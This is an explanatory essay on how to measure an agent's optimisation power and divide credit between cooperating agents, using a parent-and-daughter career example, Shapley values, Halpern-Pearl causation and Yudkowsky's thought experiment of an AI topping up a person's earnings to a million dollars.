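Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He would take some measure of how much an action disturbs the world, for better or worse, and define the optimisation in a result as the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well. If an action disturbs the world a great deal for a gain that a small disturbance would have achieved, only the small disturbance counts as optimisation.

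MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of saying how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖p′) = the sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(p(x) / p′(x))

When an action with result q raises expected utility, its score is the smallest D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ with expected utility at least that of q. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to return to a distribution as good as the default.

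This corrects the result for their three-outcome example. Getting the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3. The smallest shift from the default that gives the same expected utility changes the chances of the worst, middle and best outcomes from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. That shift is about 0.14 bits, so the certain middle outcome scores 0.14. The gamble on the extremes has a lower expected utility than the default, and it scores slightly below zero.

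The formula can give an infinite score when an action is certain to succeed. In the tidying example, the room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy by default. A robot that works half the time scores about 1 bit, and one that works 99% of the time scores about 6.6. A robot that always works scores infinity, because to match it p′ has to give an untidy room no chance, and the divergence is infinite whenever p′ rules out something that was possible under p. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allowed infinite scores, so this breaks none of their requirements, but a robot that never fails to tidy a room would get the same score as one that never fails to save the world.

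You can avoid this by swapping the two distributions and minimising D(p′‖p). The perfect robot then scores log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, the same as under the rank measure. The two measures agree whenever an action makes the single best outcome certain. A robot that works half the time scores 4.5 bits, compared with 5.5 under the rank measure's averaging. But the swap brings back the rank measure's trouble with ties. If the daughter is sure to get into the admired firm, she scores 5 bits if she prefers it even slightly, and 3 if she is indifferent.

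Neither version is convex-linear, so neither can score a distribution by averaging the scores of single outcomes. This may not matter to someone who thinks credit should depend on what an agent could be expected to achieve rather than on its luck, but it is less convenient for working out how much of one actual career was the daughter's doing.

### Other proposals

Altair had tried a utility-based measure long before he came to prefer orderings. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) started from a ranking of future states and their probabilities without the optimiser. He tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the size of expected utility. For a single action, this means dividing the gain over the default by the default. The daughter's hard work takes her from 0.5 to 5.5, so it scores 10. Adding 3 to all her utilities doesn't change her preferences,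 but her work then takes her from 3.5 to 8.5, and the score falls to about 1.4.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, found a way to express utility in bits. He turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. He then uses a code that gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, one bit shorter for each doubling. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the expected length of the world's description in that code.

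The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that these bits are only relabelled units of utility. The admired firm beats the other firm by 8 bits with the daughter's utilities as given, and by 16 if you double them. One commenter defended the scale, arguing that real agents don't always pick the best option but do pick better options more often, and that the scale could represent how much effort they put into choosing. Another commenter asked where you would get the scale from.

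In the same discussion Altair mentioned a more radical project, to find a measure that doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. An ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid water, and he takes that to be a fact about the ice. He suggested that a system is objectively being optimised when the shortest program that could produce a description of its state gets shorter. He was still working on the mathematics. A measure like this might show that something had put the world in order, but it couldn't answer the daughter's question of whether the world went her way, because the length of a description doesn't depend on what she wanted.

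A later post, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (May 2024), points out that measures based on ranking alone leave open when to assess the state. You can use the final state of a process with a fixed number of steps, but for one that goes on indefinitely you have to combine its rankings over time, and a ranking of states doesn't determine how to weigh early success against late success. At thirty, the daughter has the job she wanted. At fifty she may be running the firm or may have been sacked from it, and if the parent has died by then, the later state might be better evidence of her own steering.

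### Who gets the credit

Some measures of performance don't need a default. A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* recommended regret, the gap between what a strategy achieved and what the best possible strategy would have achieved. Regret works well for comparing strategies, but it is zero whenever the daughter ends up at the admired firm, whether she earned the post, her parent arranged it or she was picked at random.

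To say how much somebody contributed, you have to compare what happened with some default. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* predicted that anybody who tried to do without a default would use one anyway while pretending to be objective.

Suppose the admired firm is now certain to hire the daughter. If the default removes everybody's efforts, the result scores 5 bits on both the rank measure and the swapped version of Garrabrant's, and 0.95 on the utility scale that divides by 10. If the default removes only the daughter's efforts, and her parent would have got her the post regardless, she scores zero on all three. The measures give different scores for gambles and ties, but here changing the default lowers her score on each from the highest possible to zero.

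You could try to save the daughter's credit by changing the goal and leaving the default alone. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discussed a game in which you could let a stronger player, Shin, play for your side. If you only want your side to win, playing yourself is a mistake, but you may be doing very well at another goal, such as winning by yourself. The commenter saw that this could excuse anything, since whatever you do, you are very good at doing exactly that, so they proposed counting only simple goals. "Becoming an architect through my own work" is simple enough, and many people want something like it. But to know whether the daughter achieved it, you would still have to work out how much of the result was her work.

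As Yudkowsky words it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the default contains no optimisation at all. The summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) defines the measure as how improbable the outcome would be if "that process were not present", which removes only the process being measured. The two defaults are the same when there is only one optimiser, but they differ when there are more, as when a parent is helping a daughter.

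## Dividing an outcome between two agents who want the same thing

If a parent and a daughter both work towards the same career for her, some of their efforts will overlap, so we can't measure each person's contribution separately and add the two together. The following numerical example, constructed for this reference, shows the problem.

Suppose 1,024 careers are open to the daughter. She and her parent rank them identically, without ties, and each is equally likely if neither acts. Working alone, the daughter can guarantee herself one of the best 64, which is worth 4 bits on the rank measure because 64 is a sixteenth of 1,024. The parent, working alone, can get her the best career, which is worth 10 bits. If they both do everything they can, she still gets the best career, worth 10 bits.

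These scores count only what an agent can guarantee. If the daughter's efforts landed her at random among the best 64 careers, she would average about 5.4 bits, because nearly all of them rank above the 64th.

### Three ways to give credit

You could credit each of them with what they would achieve alone, which gives the daughter 4 bits and the parent 10. But that adds up to 14 bits, and no career is worth more than 10. The total is too high because either of them could have got her into the best 64 careers, and this method credits both in full for doing so.

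You could instead credit each of them with what they add to the other's work. Without the daughter's efforts the result would still be worth 10 bits, so she adds nothing. Without the parent's it would be worth 4, so the parent adds 6. This leaves 4 bits credited to neither, because either of them could have reached the best 64 alone.

The Shapley value, a standard tool of cooperative game theory, averages what each agent adds over every order in which they could have joined in. The daughter adds 4 bits if she comes first and none if she comes second, so she gets 2. The parent adds 10 or 6, and gets 8. In general,

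credit of agent i = the average, over all orders of joining, of v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)

where v is the number of bits that a group can guarantee without the others. The credits always add up to what the whole group achieves, here 10 bits.

The Shapley values add up to this total because they split the overlap equally, which is only a convention. The daughter's 2 bits don't represent anything she could have withheld, since she would have had the same career if she had done nothing. Her credit doesn't shrink as her parent gets stronger. If there were a million careers and the parent could secure the best of them, the daughter would still get 2 bits, provided she could manage 4 alone.

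Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared such methods as ways of blaming the members of a team for falling short of the best possible result. One method assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made while the others carried on as before. They pointed out that this blame can add up to more than the shortfall. If the parent and daughter both do nothing, for example, they fall 10 bits short, but the method assigns 4 bits of blame to the daughter and 10 to the parent. These figures match their credit for working alone, because both calculations start with the two of them idle. If you instead start with both working and ask what would be lost if one stopped, you get 0 and 6. So the choice between these two kinds of credit is also a choice between defaults.

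The Shapley value avoids assigning too much blame, but Triantafyllou and colleagues showed that it can assign an agent more blame for doing better. In the earlier example, the daughter's utilities are 10 for the admired firm, 2 for another firm and 0 for no work. If she applies to the admired firm, she is certain to get in if her parent calls a friend there, but otherwise has a one in ten chance. The other firm will take her either way. If the parent doesn't call, applying to the admired firm is worth 1 to her on average, and joining the other firm is worth 2. Yet her Shapley share of the blame is 0.5 if she applies to the admired firm and 4 if she joins the other, because joining the other firm also rules out the result that she and her parent could have reached together. An agent that wanted to minimise its blame would therefore sometimes choose the worse option.

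The Shapley value also becomes hard to calculate as the team grows, because you need to know what every possible subgroup would have achieved. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which proposes a way to train teams of AI agents, approximates the Shapley value for each worker agent by taking the team's actual reward and subtracting the reward it would have got with that agent masked out. This is a poor approximation when two agents can each do the same job, and it would give the daughter 0 bits instead of 2.

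### Leaving slack

Now suppose the parent narrows the careers down to the best 2^s and then stops, leaving s bits of slack. Suppose too that the daughter can narrow whatever range she is given to its best sixteenth, or to a single career if there are 16 or fewer. She then adds s bits or 4 bits, whichever is smaller, and

total = 10 − s + the smaller of s and 4

| Slack left (s) | Parent narrows to | Daughter narrows to | Daughter adds | Total |
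|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | the best 1 | the best 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 4 bits | the best 16 | the best 1 | 4 bits | 10 bits |
| 6 bits | the best 64 | the best 4 | 4 bits | 8 bits |

With 4 bits of slack, she gets the same career as she would with none, but she picks it from the 16 herself. Slack doesn't worsen the outcome if it is within her ability and she uses it well. With 6 bits, she can't reliably single out the best career, and can only guarantee one at least as good as the fourth-best. Each further bit of slack takes another bit off what she can guarantee, until at 10 bits the parent has done nothing and she gets only the 4 bits she could manage alone.

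With 4 bits of slack, the three methods also agree about credit, because the two contributions don't overlap. The parent's work alone would guarantee 6 bits and hers alone would guarantee 4, which add up to the 10 they achieve together. With only 2 bits of slack, some overlap remains, so the methods differ. Alone, the parent would get 4 bits and she would get 8. The parent adds 2 bits to her work, and she adds 6 to the parent's. The Shapley value gives the parent 3 bits and her 7.

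Slack does expose her to her own mistakes. If she has 4 bits of slack and ends up with the worst of the 16 careers, she gets 6 bits, 4 fewer than if her parent had decided everything. If she picked one of the 16 at random, she would average about 7.2 bits. She wants the best career as much as her parent does, so any loss comes from misjudgement or bad luck.

She can lose at most s bits by misusing s bits of slack. If the parent leaves 6 bits or fewer, even her worst mistake leaves her with the 64th career or better, which is the best she could have guaranteed without help. But bits measure only rank, so she might like the 16th career almost as much as the first, or she might hate it.

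### What the example assumes

The free slack depends heavily on the assumption that the daughter's skill works just as well on a short list of excellent careers as on the full list. Suppose she can recognise the best 64 careers but can't tell them apart. If her parent leaves her the best 16, she adds nothing, and together they can guarantee only 6 bits. Each bit of slack up to the sixth lowers the guaranteed total by one bit, and further slack leaves it at 4.

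In practice, someone who finds it hard to get interviews may know better than anyone which of two offers she would enjoy, while someone else may be able to avoid bad jobs but have no idea how to choose between good ones. The example also assumes that the parent knows her ranking perfectly, which removes one of the most common reasons for leaving a decision to the person it affects.

The parent must also not interfere after leaving the slack. A parent who leaves 16 careers open but steps in whenever the child is about to choose the wrong one has left no slack, because the child gets the best career whatever she does. So even if the parent never stepped in, we can't tell how much slack the child had unless we know what the parent would have done if the child had chosen badly.

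It also matters which outcomes the parent leaves open. The example leaves her the 16 best, so her mistakes are limited. If the parent instead settled only where she trains, the 16 careers still open might be spread evenly through the ranking, at 1st, 65th and so on down to 961st. She would have the same number of options and could still reach the best one, but the worst would be worth less than 0.1 bits. Because s only counts the options that remain, it does not reflect this difference.

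The two agents in the example duplicate each other's work, but in other cases each needs the other. If the daughter can't get the job without her parent's introduction, and the introduction is useless without her talent, each achieves nothing alone and adds the full 10 bits to the other's work. The Shapley value gives them 5 bits each. The amounts they add now sum to 20 bits, double the total, whereas in the original example they summed to less than the total.

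### When either of two causes would have been enough

The daughter's efforts can be among the causes of the result even if they add nothing to it. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such cases at length, because the obvious definition of a cause is counterfactual dependence, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it, and this definition fails whenever a backup would have produced the same effect.

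Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, considered two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match alone would burn down the forest. On the obvious definition, a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, so neither match caused the fire.

Halpern and Pearl instead test for dependence under altered circumstances. They describe a situation by a set of variables, with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if:

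- both of them actually happened;
- you can change some other facts so that the outcome now depends on the event;
- those changes leave alone the process that led from the event to the outcome, so that the outcome still happens if you keep the event and put any of the intermediate steps back to what they really were;
- no part of the event is superfluous.

If we take away the second match, the fire depends on the first, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. In another version of the story, the forest burns only if both matches fall, so the fire depends on each match without any change to the circumstances.

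The third condition matters when one cause acts before another can. Suppose the admired firm hires anyone who impresses its interviewers or has the backing of the parent's friend. If the daughter has both from the start, both are causes of her getting the job. Suppose instead that the friend waits for the results and will step in only if she has done badly. She does well and gets the job. Her interview is a cause, but the friend's readiness to help isn't. The job depends on that readiness only if we imagine a bad interview, and if we then restore the fact that the friend didn't step in, she doesn't get the job. In a third case, the friend signs the contract before the daughter arrives, and the interview is a formality. The friend's backing is then a cause and the daughter's performance isn't.

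In all three cases she would have got the job even if she had interviewed badly, so her good interview makes no contribution if we measure it by what it adds. It is still a cause of her getting the job in two of them. Someone who cares about causing her own success, and not about whether it would have happened anyway, has reason to prefer a parent who waits in reserve to one who acts first.

Halpern and Pearl stress that these verdicts depend on the model. If you leave out the variable for whether the friend actually stepped in, the friend's readiness counts as a cause too. They regard this as a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better.

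We can also use their definition to ask what caused one result *as opposed to* another. In their example, heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain didn't cause the fire, but it did cause the forest to burn in June as opposed to May. Similarly, we can say that the parent in the 1,024-career example caused the daughter to have the best career as opposed to another of the best 64.

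Being a cause is still all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added degrees by counting how many other facts you have to change before the outcome depends on the event. If the smallest number is k, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and an event that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1. The degrees therefore don't have to add up to 1, and they aren't shares of anything. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) used this definition as the starting point for a model of how people judge responsibility in groups.

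If the parent and daughter both work at full strength and at the same time, each has a degree of 1/2 for her having a career among the best 64, because the result depends on either one's work only if the other's is removed. For her having the very best career, the parent has a degree of 1 and she has 0. This agrees with the Shapley value, which gave her half of the 4 overlapping bits and none of the other 6. The two measures differ when both agents are indispensable, because each then has a degree of 1 but a Shapley value of half.

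The case is harder when the friend waits in reserve. If we hold fixed the fact that the friend didn't step in, the job depends on the daughter's interview with no further changes, so her degree is 1. But this means imagining that she interviews badly and the friend, who was ready to help, does nothing. Chockler and Halpern discuss an equivalent case, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's perfectly aimed rock would have. They suggest that we may want to exclude a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, since he never misses. Suzy's degree then falls from 1 to 1/2. Similarly, the less plausible it is that the parent's friend would let the daughter fail, the stronger the case for giving her 1/2.

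The daughter may not know which situation she is in. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Despite the name, it applies to good results too. If the daughter thinks it equally likely that the firm already has the friend's backing, which would be enough without her, and that it has no other help, her degree of blame is 3/4, the average of 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Neither definition is meant to measure moral responsibility, since both ignore what the agent intended and what else the agent could have done.

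### Models of two agents acting on one system

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, faced a similar problem with people who work alongside machines. They argued that counting the changes needed to make an action decisive has limited use for designing such systems. It applies to one known set of actions, whereas a designer wants the human's average contribution over many uncertain cases. Their alternative is

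human share = H(Z given everything the machine did) / H(Z)

where Z is the action that the human and machine end up taking and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The share is 0 if the machine's part settles the result and 1 if the machine's part tells you nothing about it.

To apply this to the daughter, we need to consider many families, because a single career that is certain to happen has no uncertainty to divide. Suppose the best career varies from daughter to daughter, with all 1,024 careers equally likely, so that H(Z) is 10 bits. If the parents leave no slack, you can tell the career from what they did, so the daughters' share is 0. If the parents leave 4 bits of slack, the daughters' share is 4/10.

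The formula measures who settles the outcome, regardless of how well they choose. Daughters who picked at random from the 16 careers left to them would get the same 4/10 share as daughters who always picked the best. With 6 bits of slack the share rises to 6/10, although each daughter can steer only 4 of those bits and the other 2 are left to chance. Her share includes those 2 bits because the model is built on the assumption that the human settles whatever the machine leaves open.

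Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which a machine classifies each object as a target or not, and a human decides whether to fire. The human has the final word, but a sensible operator will usually follow a machine that is much better at classifying objects, so the operator's share can be low. They concluded that rules requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since they don't ensure that the human has much influence. The daughter would be in much the same position if her parent let her make every decision but gave advice so good that she always took it.

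Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for single events. One compares the beliefs a person acted on with those she would have formed from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. If both sources would have led her to the same beliefs, her share of the responsibility is 0.5. If the daughter and her parent each work out independently that a firm is about to fail, this measure gives each of them half the credit for her knowing it, just as the Shapley value splits the overlap in their efforts.

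Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, models two optimisers that push the same system along a row of three states. The system moves by a weighted average of their pushes:

combined push = ξ × (push of the first) + (1 − ξ) × (push of the second)

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the first optimiser's power. Marks gives them opposite preferences and concludes that each would prefer the other to have no influence.

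If the two optimisers have the same preferences and the same push, the weighted average of their pushes is that same push, so ξ drops out and the system moves identically whichever optimiser has the power. The weaker optimiser no longer has any reason to want the stronger one gone. But this model can't represent help, because two optimisers pushing together move the system no further than either would alone. It also can't divide credit for the outcome between them.

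A definition of control that Marks takes from Garrabrant is more useful here. An agent controls whether something happens if it has one action that ensures it and another that prevents it, whatever the rest of the world does. If the parent's plan is fixed, the daughter controls whether she gets the best career only if the plan allows her to miss it. When the parent leaves no slack, she will certainly get that career and can't prevent it, so she doesn't control the outcome. With 4 bits of slack she can either get it or miss it, so she has control.

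Another approach dispenses with the list of outcomes and looks at how well part of a system cancels out disturbances. Take a room with a heater controlled by a thermostat. Measure how much the room's temperature changes when the weather outside changes slightly. Then hold the heater at its current output, so that it can't respond, and measure again. The heater's score is

−log₂ (change when the heater can respond / change when it can't)

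Suppose a weak heater alone would reduce the effect of the weather on a room's temperature to 1/16, which scores 4 bits, and a strong one alone would reduce it to 1/1,024, which scores 10 bits. If both respond in proportion to how far the room is from the same target temperature, together they reduce the effect to 1/1,039. Holding the weak heater's output steady would raise this only to 1/1,024, so the weak heater scores just 0.02 bits beside the strong one. The strong heater scores 6.02 bits beside the weak one. These scores are very close to the 0 and 6 bits that the daughter and parent added to each other's work, although this calculation uses no ranking or default probabilities.

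The measure scores responsiveness, so a heater that runs at full power all day scores zero, even if the room would freeze without it. A daughter who worked equally hard whatever happened would also score zero, no matter how much that work contributed to her career. And because the measure is based only on small changes, it can miss the effects of a large one. If a cold spell pushed the strong heater to its limit, the weak heater would then matter a great deal.

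## The view that the outcome must depend on your choices

On this view, you steer an outcome only if it would have been different had you chosen differently. A capable helper can then end your steering without changing anything you do. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with sums of money, which seem to make each party's contribution easy to measure.

### The million-dollar case

An extremely powerful AI studies your mind and circumstances and forecasts that you will earn $999,750 without help. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn $999,750, as you would have without the gift. How much of this outcome did you achieve by your own strength?

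Yudkowsky answers with an argument between two views. On the contented view, you made 99.975% of the money and the AI only 0.025%. On the discontented view, the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing, so your attempt to steer your future was an illusion.

The contented speaker points out that the AI gives you $250 and then leaves, so if you stopped working at that point, you would end up with $250. The discontented speaker replies that if you were going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given you a million instead.

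The contented speaker then tries to make this look absurd. Suppose the AI had made sure of your million by giving you $1,000,000 whatever you earned. With the $999,750 you earned yourself, you would have had $1,999,750. Surely, the contented speaker says, that AI would have interfered with your life more than one that gave you $250. The discontented speaker replies that it would have interfered less, because every dollar you earned would have added a dollar to the total. But the complaint would return if the AI had given you the same million because it wanted you to have *exactly* $1,999,750.

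The table compares the four helpers, assuming that their forecasts are always right. Here e is the amount you earn.

| Helper | Final sum | Gift if you earn $999,750 | Final sum if you earn $999,750 | Final sum if you earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to a million | $1,000,000, or e if that is more | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives $250 whatever you do | e + $250 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 |
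| Gives a flat million | e + $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Wants you to have exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

The flat-million helper and the exact-sum helper each give you a million dollars, and you do the same work and end up with the same amount. They differ only in what they would have done if you had been going to earn a different amount. A year of idleness would have cost you $999,750 with the flat-million helper and nothing with the exact-sum helper. Working harder would also have gained you nothing with the exact-sum helper, which would have to take away any earnings above $1,999,750. The same comparison holds for the two helpers that give you $250.

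The discontented speaker slightly overstates the complaint about the top-up helper. That AI only makes sure you have at least a million dollars, so if you could have earned $1,200,000 by working weekends, you would have kept all of it. You might therefore have had some say in whether you got more than the guaranteed million. The claim that you steered nothing is right only if you couldn't have earned more than that.

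You couldn't tell from one person's year which kind of helper was at work, but you might from several people's. If the AI gives $250 to someone who goes on to earn $999,750 and $400,000 to someone who goes on to earn $600,000, it is probably topping them both up to $1 million. The parent who would have hired twice as many tutors if the daughter had worked half as hard is also a top-up helper, and you might be able to tell by comparing her with her brothers and sisters.

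### Two ways to imagine doing nothing

The two speakers agree about everything that happened. They disagree about what would have happened if you had done nothing, because they imagine it differently. If g(f) is the gift the AI makes when it forecasts earnings of f, they are using different formulas for your final sum:

with the gift held fixed: final sum = e + g(999,750)

with the gift following the forecast: final sum = e + g(e)

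The contented speaker imagines you acting differently but still holding the $250. On that formula, all four helpers leave you in full control, since each dollar you fail to earn makes you a dollar poorer. The discontented speaker imagines you deciding differently, which also changes the forecast and the gift. On that formula, your earnings make no difference to how much you end up with if you have the exact-sum helper, and with the top-up helper they make no difference below a million dollars.

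The second formula is open to dispute because the AI pays first, based on a forecast, and nothing you do afterwards can change the payment. If the AI instead waited until the end of the year and made up whatever you were short, your earnings would cause the gift in the ordinary way, and nobody would dispute the formula.

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, has the same feature. In the version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a superintelligent Predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The Predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. It has been right about all thousand people you have watched play. It has already gone, so the contents can't change.

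Some people take both boxes, reasoning that the other box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Others take only the opaque box, because everyone who did so before them got $1,000,000 and everyone who took both got $1,000. Yudkowsky, who is in the second group, treats your decision as the result of a calculation that happens both in your head and in the Predictor's model of you. If you imagine a different result, you have to imagine it in both places. The discontented speaker reasons about the AI's gift in the same way.

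The choice of formula would affect how you behaved if you knew about the top-up helper. Suppose you dislike work, care only about money and could never earn more than a million. If you think the gift follows the forecast, you will not work. If you treat the gift as fixed, you will work, because any money you earn comes on top of the gift. If the AI forecasts correctly, you will have a million dollars either way, but in the second case you will have worked all year for it.

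Yudkowsky argues that no experiment can settle the matter, because the rival theories agree about the result of whatever you actually do and disagree only about the decisions you didn't make. Each side would still propose a test, he says. Someone who treats the contents of the boxes as fixed would want an outside force that the Predictor hadn't foreseen to make the choice for you. Yudkowsky's side would suggest deciding the other way once to see what happens.

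In the case of the top-up helper, each test would give the result its supporters expect. If an illness that the AI couldn't have foreseen kept you from working, you would end up with $250. If you decided to take the year off, and the AI foresaw the decision, you would end up with a million. The second test is more relevant because the complaint is that your *decisions* make no difference. But the contented speaker is still partly right, because your work did protect you against being left with $250.

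Yudkowsky also recommends his method because people who use it get more money in problems like Newcomb's. That is a good reason to use it when making a decision, but less clearly a reason to use it afterwards to judge who steered your life.

### How much depends on Newcomb's problem

You can share most of the discontented speaker's complaint without agreeing with Yudkowsky about the boxes. Yudkowsky observes that all decision theories agree that if you bind yourself, before the Predictor examines you, to take only the opaque box, your resolution causes the Predictor to put the million in. Similarly, if you had become idle a year before the AI made its forecast, your idleness would have caused the AI to give you more. So even someone who takes both boxes should accept that your settled habits of work made no difference to whether you got your million. The dispute is only about decisions you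 make after the forecast, with everything before it unchanged.

One can also state the complaint without Yudkowsky's theory of decisions. He and Nate Soares later developed a successor called functional decision theory, which asks you to suppose that your decision procedure gives an answer it doesn't in fact give. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He also asks why Yudkowsky and Soares suppose something mathematically false, when they could suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses the other option. Such agents are possible, so it isn't strange to imagine that you are one. In those terms, the discontented speaker is saying that if you had been the kind of person who takes the year off, the AI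 would have given you a million.

Perfect forecasts are not essential either. Suppose the top-up helper tries to predict only whether you will work, earning $999,750, or do nothing. It gives $250 if it expects you to work and $1,000,000 if it expects you to be idle. If it is right with probability p in either case, your average final sum is

if you work: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,999,750

if you do nothing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $250

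Working therefore gains you (1 − p) × $1,999,500 on average. If the AI is only guessing, p is one half and your work is worth $999,750. If the AI is right 90% of the time, your work is worth $199,950, and if it is right 99% of the time, your work is worth $19,995.

An AI could reach the higher figures without knowing everything about you. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't predict what you would draw but can easily predict whether you would take one box or two. He thinks a person can simplify a problem until only a small part of them is deciding it, and a predictor needs to model only that part. Someone who would never pass up the chance of a year's rest may be very easy to top up.

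### Why determinism is different

You could object that if physics already determines your future, it never depended on your choices, so the AI has nothing to take away. Yudkowsky had addressed this in a series of posts in June 2008, and his discontented speaker summarises the answer: you are part of physics, so physics also determines anything you determine.

*Thou Art Physics* traces the worry to a mistaken picture in which "me" and "physics" compete to cause the future, so that if physics causes all of it, there seems to be nothing left for you to cause. Yudkowsky replies that you are part of physics. The physical process that leads to your action includes your weighing of the options, your temptations and your attempts to do better. He even thinks that control *requires* determinism, at least in the parts of the world you control, because planning could only bring something about if your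 plans were lawfully connected to what followed.

*Timeless Control* imagines a Determinator to show what it would take for your choices not to matter. At six in the morning, it writes down what you will choose at seven and, separately, whether a light bulb will be on at two minutes past seven. In that world, the bulb would be the same whatever you chose. In our world, however, the state of things at six leads to your choice, which leads to the state of the bulb. Nobody could use the state of the world at six to calculate whether the bulb will be on without first calculating your choice. So "the state of the world at six determined everything" and "if I hadn't flipped the switch, the bulb would be off" can both be true.

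Yudkowsky also imagines a world where outcomes are fixed in advance. An alien Author has written a novel and is re-enacting it with living people. The novel includes the Second World War, so if Hitler refuses to play his part, hidden machinery changes his mind or gives someone else dreams of grandeur. This machinery determines events in that world by putting them back on course. Yudkowsky sees no sign of such machinery in our world.

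The top-up helper is machinery of this kind. Before the AI arrives, your character and circumstances affect your final sum through the work they lead you to do. The AI adds a second route, because they also determine its forecast, which determines its gift. Both routes are equally physical and may be equally deterministic. If you are lazier, you earn less but the AI gives you that much more, so the routes cancel out and your final sum no longer depends on your character and circumstances.

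This also explains why Yudkowsky objects to the AI but not to an ordinary upbringing. In *The Ultimate Source*, he considers someone who runs into a burning orphanage to save a child, partly because they read superhero comics in childhood. He denies that the comics' writers made the decision, because they never pictured this fire or the consequences of going in, and they didn't agonise over the choice. The AI, by contrast, looks over your alternatives before you do and settles the result.

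His answer won't satisfy someone who thinks determinism rules out steering altogether, but that person has no special complaint about the AI, since on their view there was no steering for it to take away. One commenter on *Thou Art Physics* suggested that we might be machines with some real randomness in us. If so, no forecast could be perfect, and your work would keep some of its value beside an AI that pays in advance, but not beside one that waits and tops you up at the end of the year, unless you earned more than a million.

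Two later posts apply Yudkowsky's argument about physics to superintelligent machines. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024) argues that a machine that predicts your behaviour doesn't make your decisions, just as physics doesn't. If the machine shows you a proof that you will do something, you can ignore it and do something else, so your decision determines which proofs can be correct. Commenters replied that a machine able to predict you could also work backwards from the decision it wanted and arrange your circumstances to produce it. One compared this to boiling a kettle, which you control without directing each molecule. The author answered that if you were manipulated strongly enough for this to work, you would no longer be the same person. Another commenter doubted this, because friends also arrange each other's circumstances, such as by seating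 two people together at dinner in the hope that they will fall in love.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025) concludes that a gap in optimisation power doesn't by itself remove the weaker agent's agency. This may be right about who makes your decisions. In the million-dollar case, the AI doesn't influence your decision to work. You make it for your own reasons, and it is as much yours as any decision could be. But the discontented speaker complains that the decision made no difference to the money.

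### Whether the helper's reasoning should matter

The contented speaker's last objection doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. The discontented speaker would not have complained if the AI had only $250 to give, or if it had chosen the same gift after a less detailed forecast. So how well the discontented speaker's life goes seems to depend on the AI's exact reasoning, as well as on what the AI does and how things turn out. The contented speaker asks how a well-meaning AI could help someone with preferences like that. And wasn't the point of taking only the opaque box that you care about what works?

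Yudkowsky's discontented speaker replies that whether it matters who brings about an outcome depends on the problem. If you are trying to cure cancer, you don't care whether you or the AI finds the cure. But the question here is why you would want to make a million dollars by your own efforts, and then how it happens is part of what you care about. A helper should respect that wish, even though it depends on the details of the helper's own reasoning. The speaker adds that an AI's reasoning affects what it does, since an AI that wasn't trying to bring you up to exactly a million probably wouldn't have given you exactly $250.

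This defends the preference without making it easier to satisfy. One reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler version that depends only on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. This handles both of the contented speaker's examples. An AI with only $250 to give could not have made up a larger shortfall, and one with a rough forecast would often have failed to predict that you would slack off. Neither would have fully cancelled the effect of your idleness. We can judge this without knowing anything else about how they think, so two AIs that reason differently but would give the same amount in every case count as equally good or bad.

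The value of your year still depends on things that never happened, but so does the value of other things people care about. For example, if a friend visits you in hospital, it may matter to you whether they would have come without being paid.

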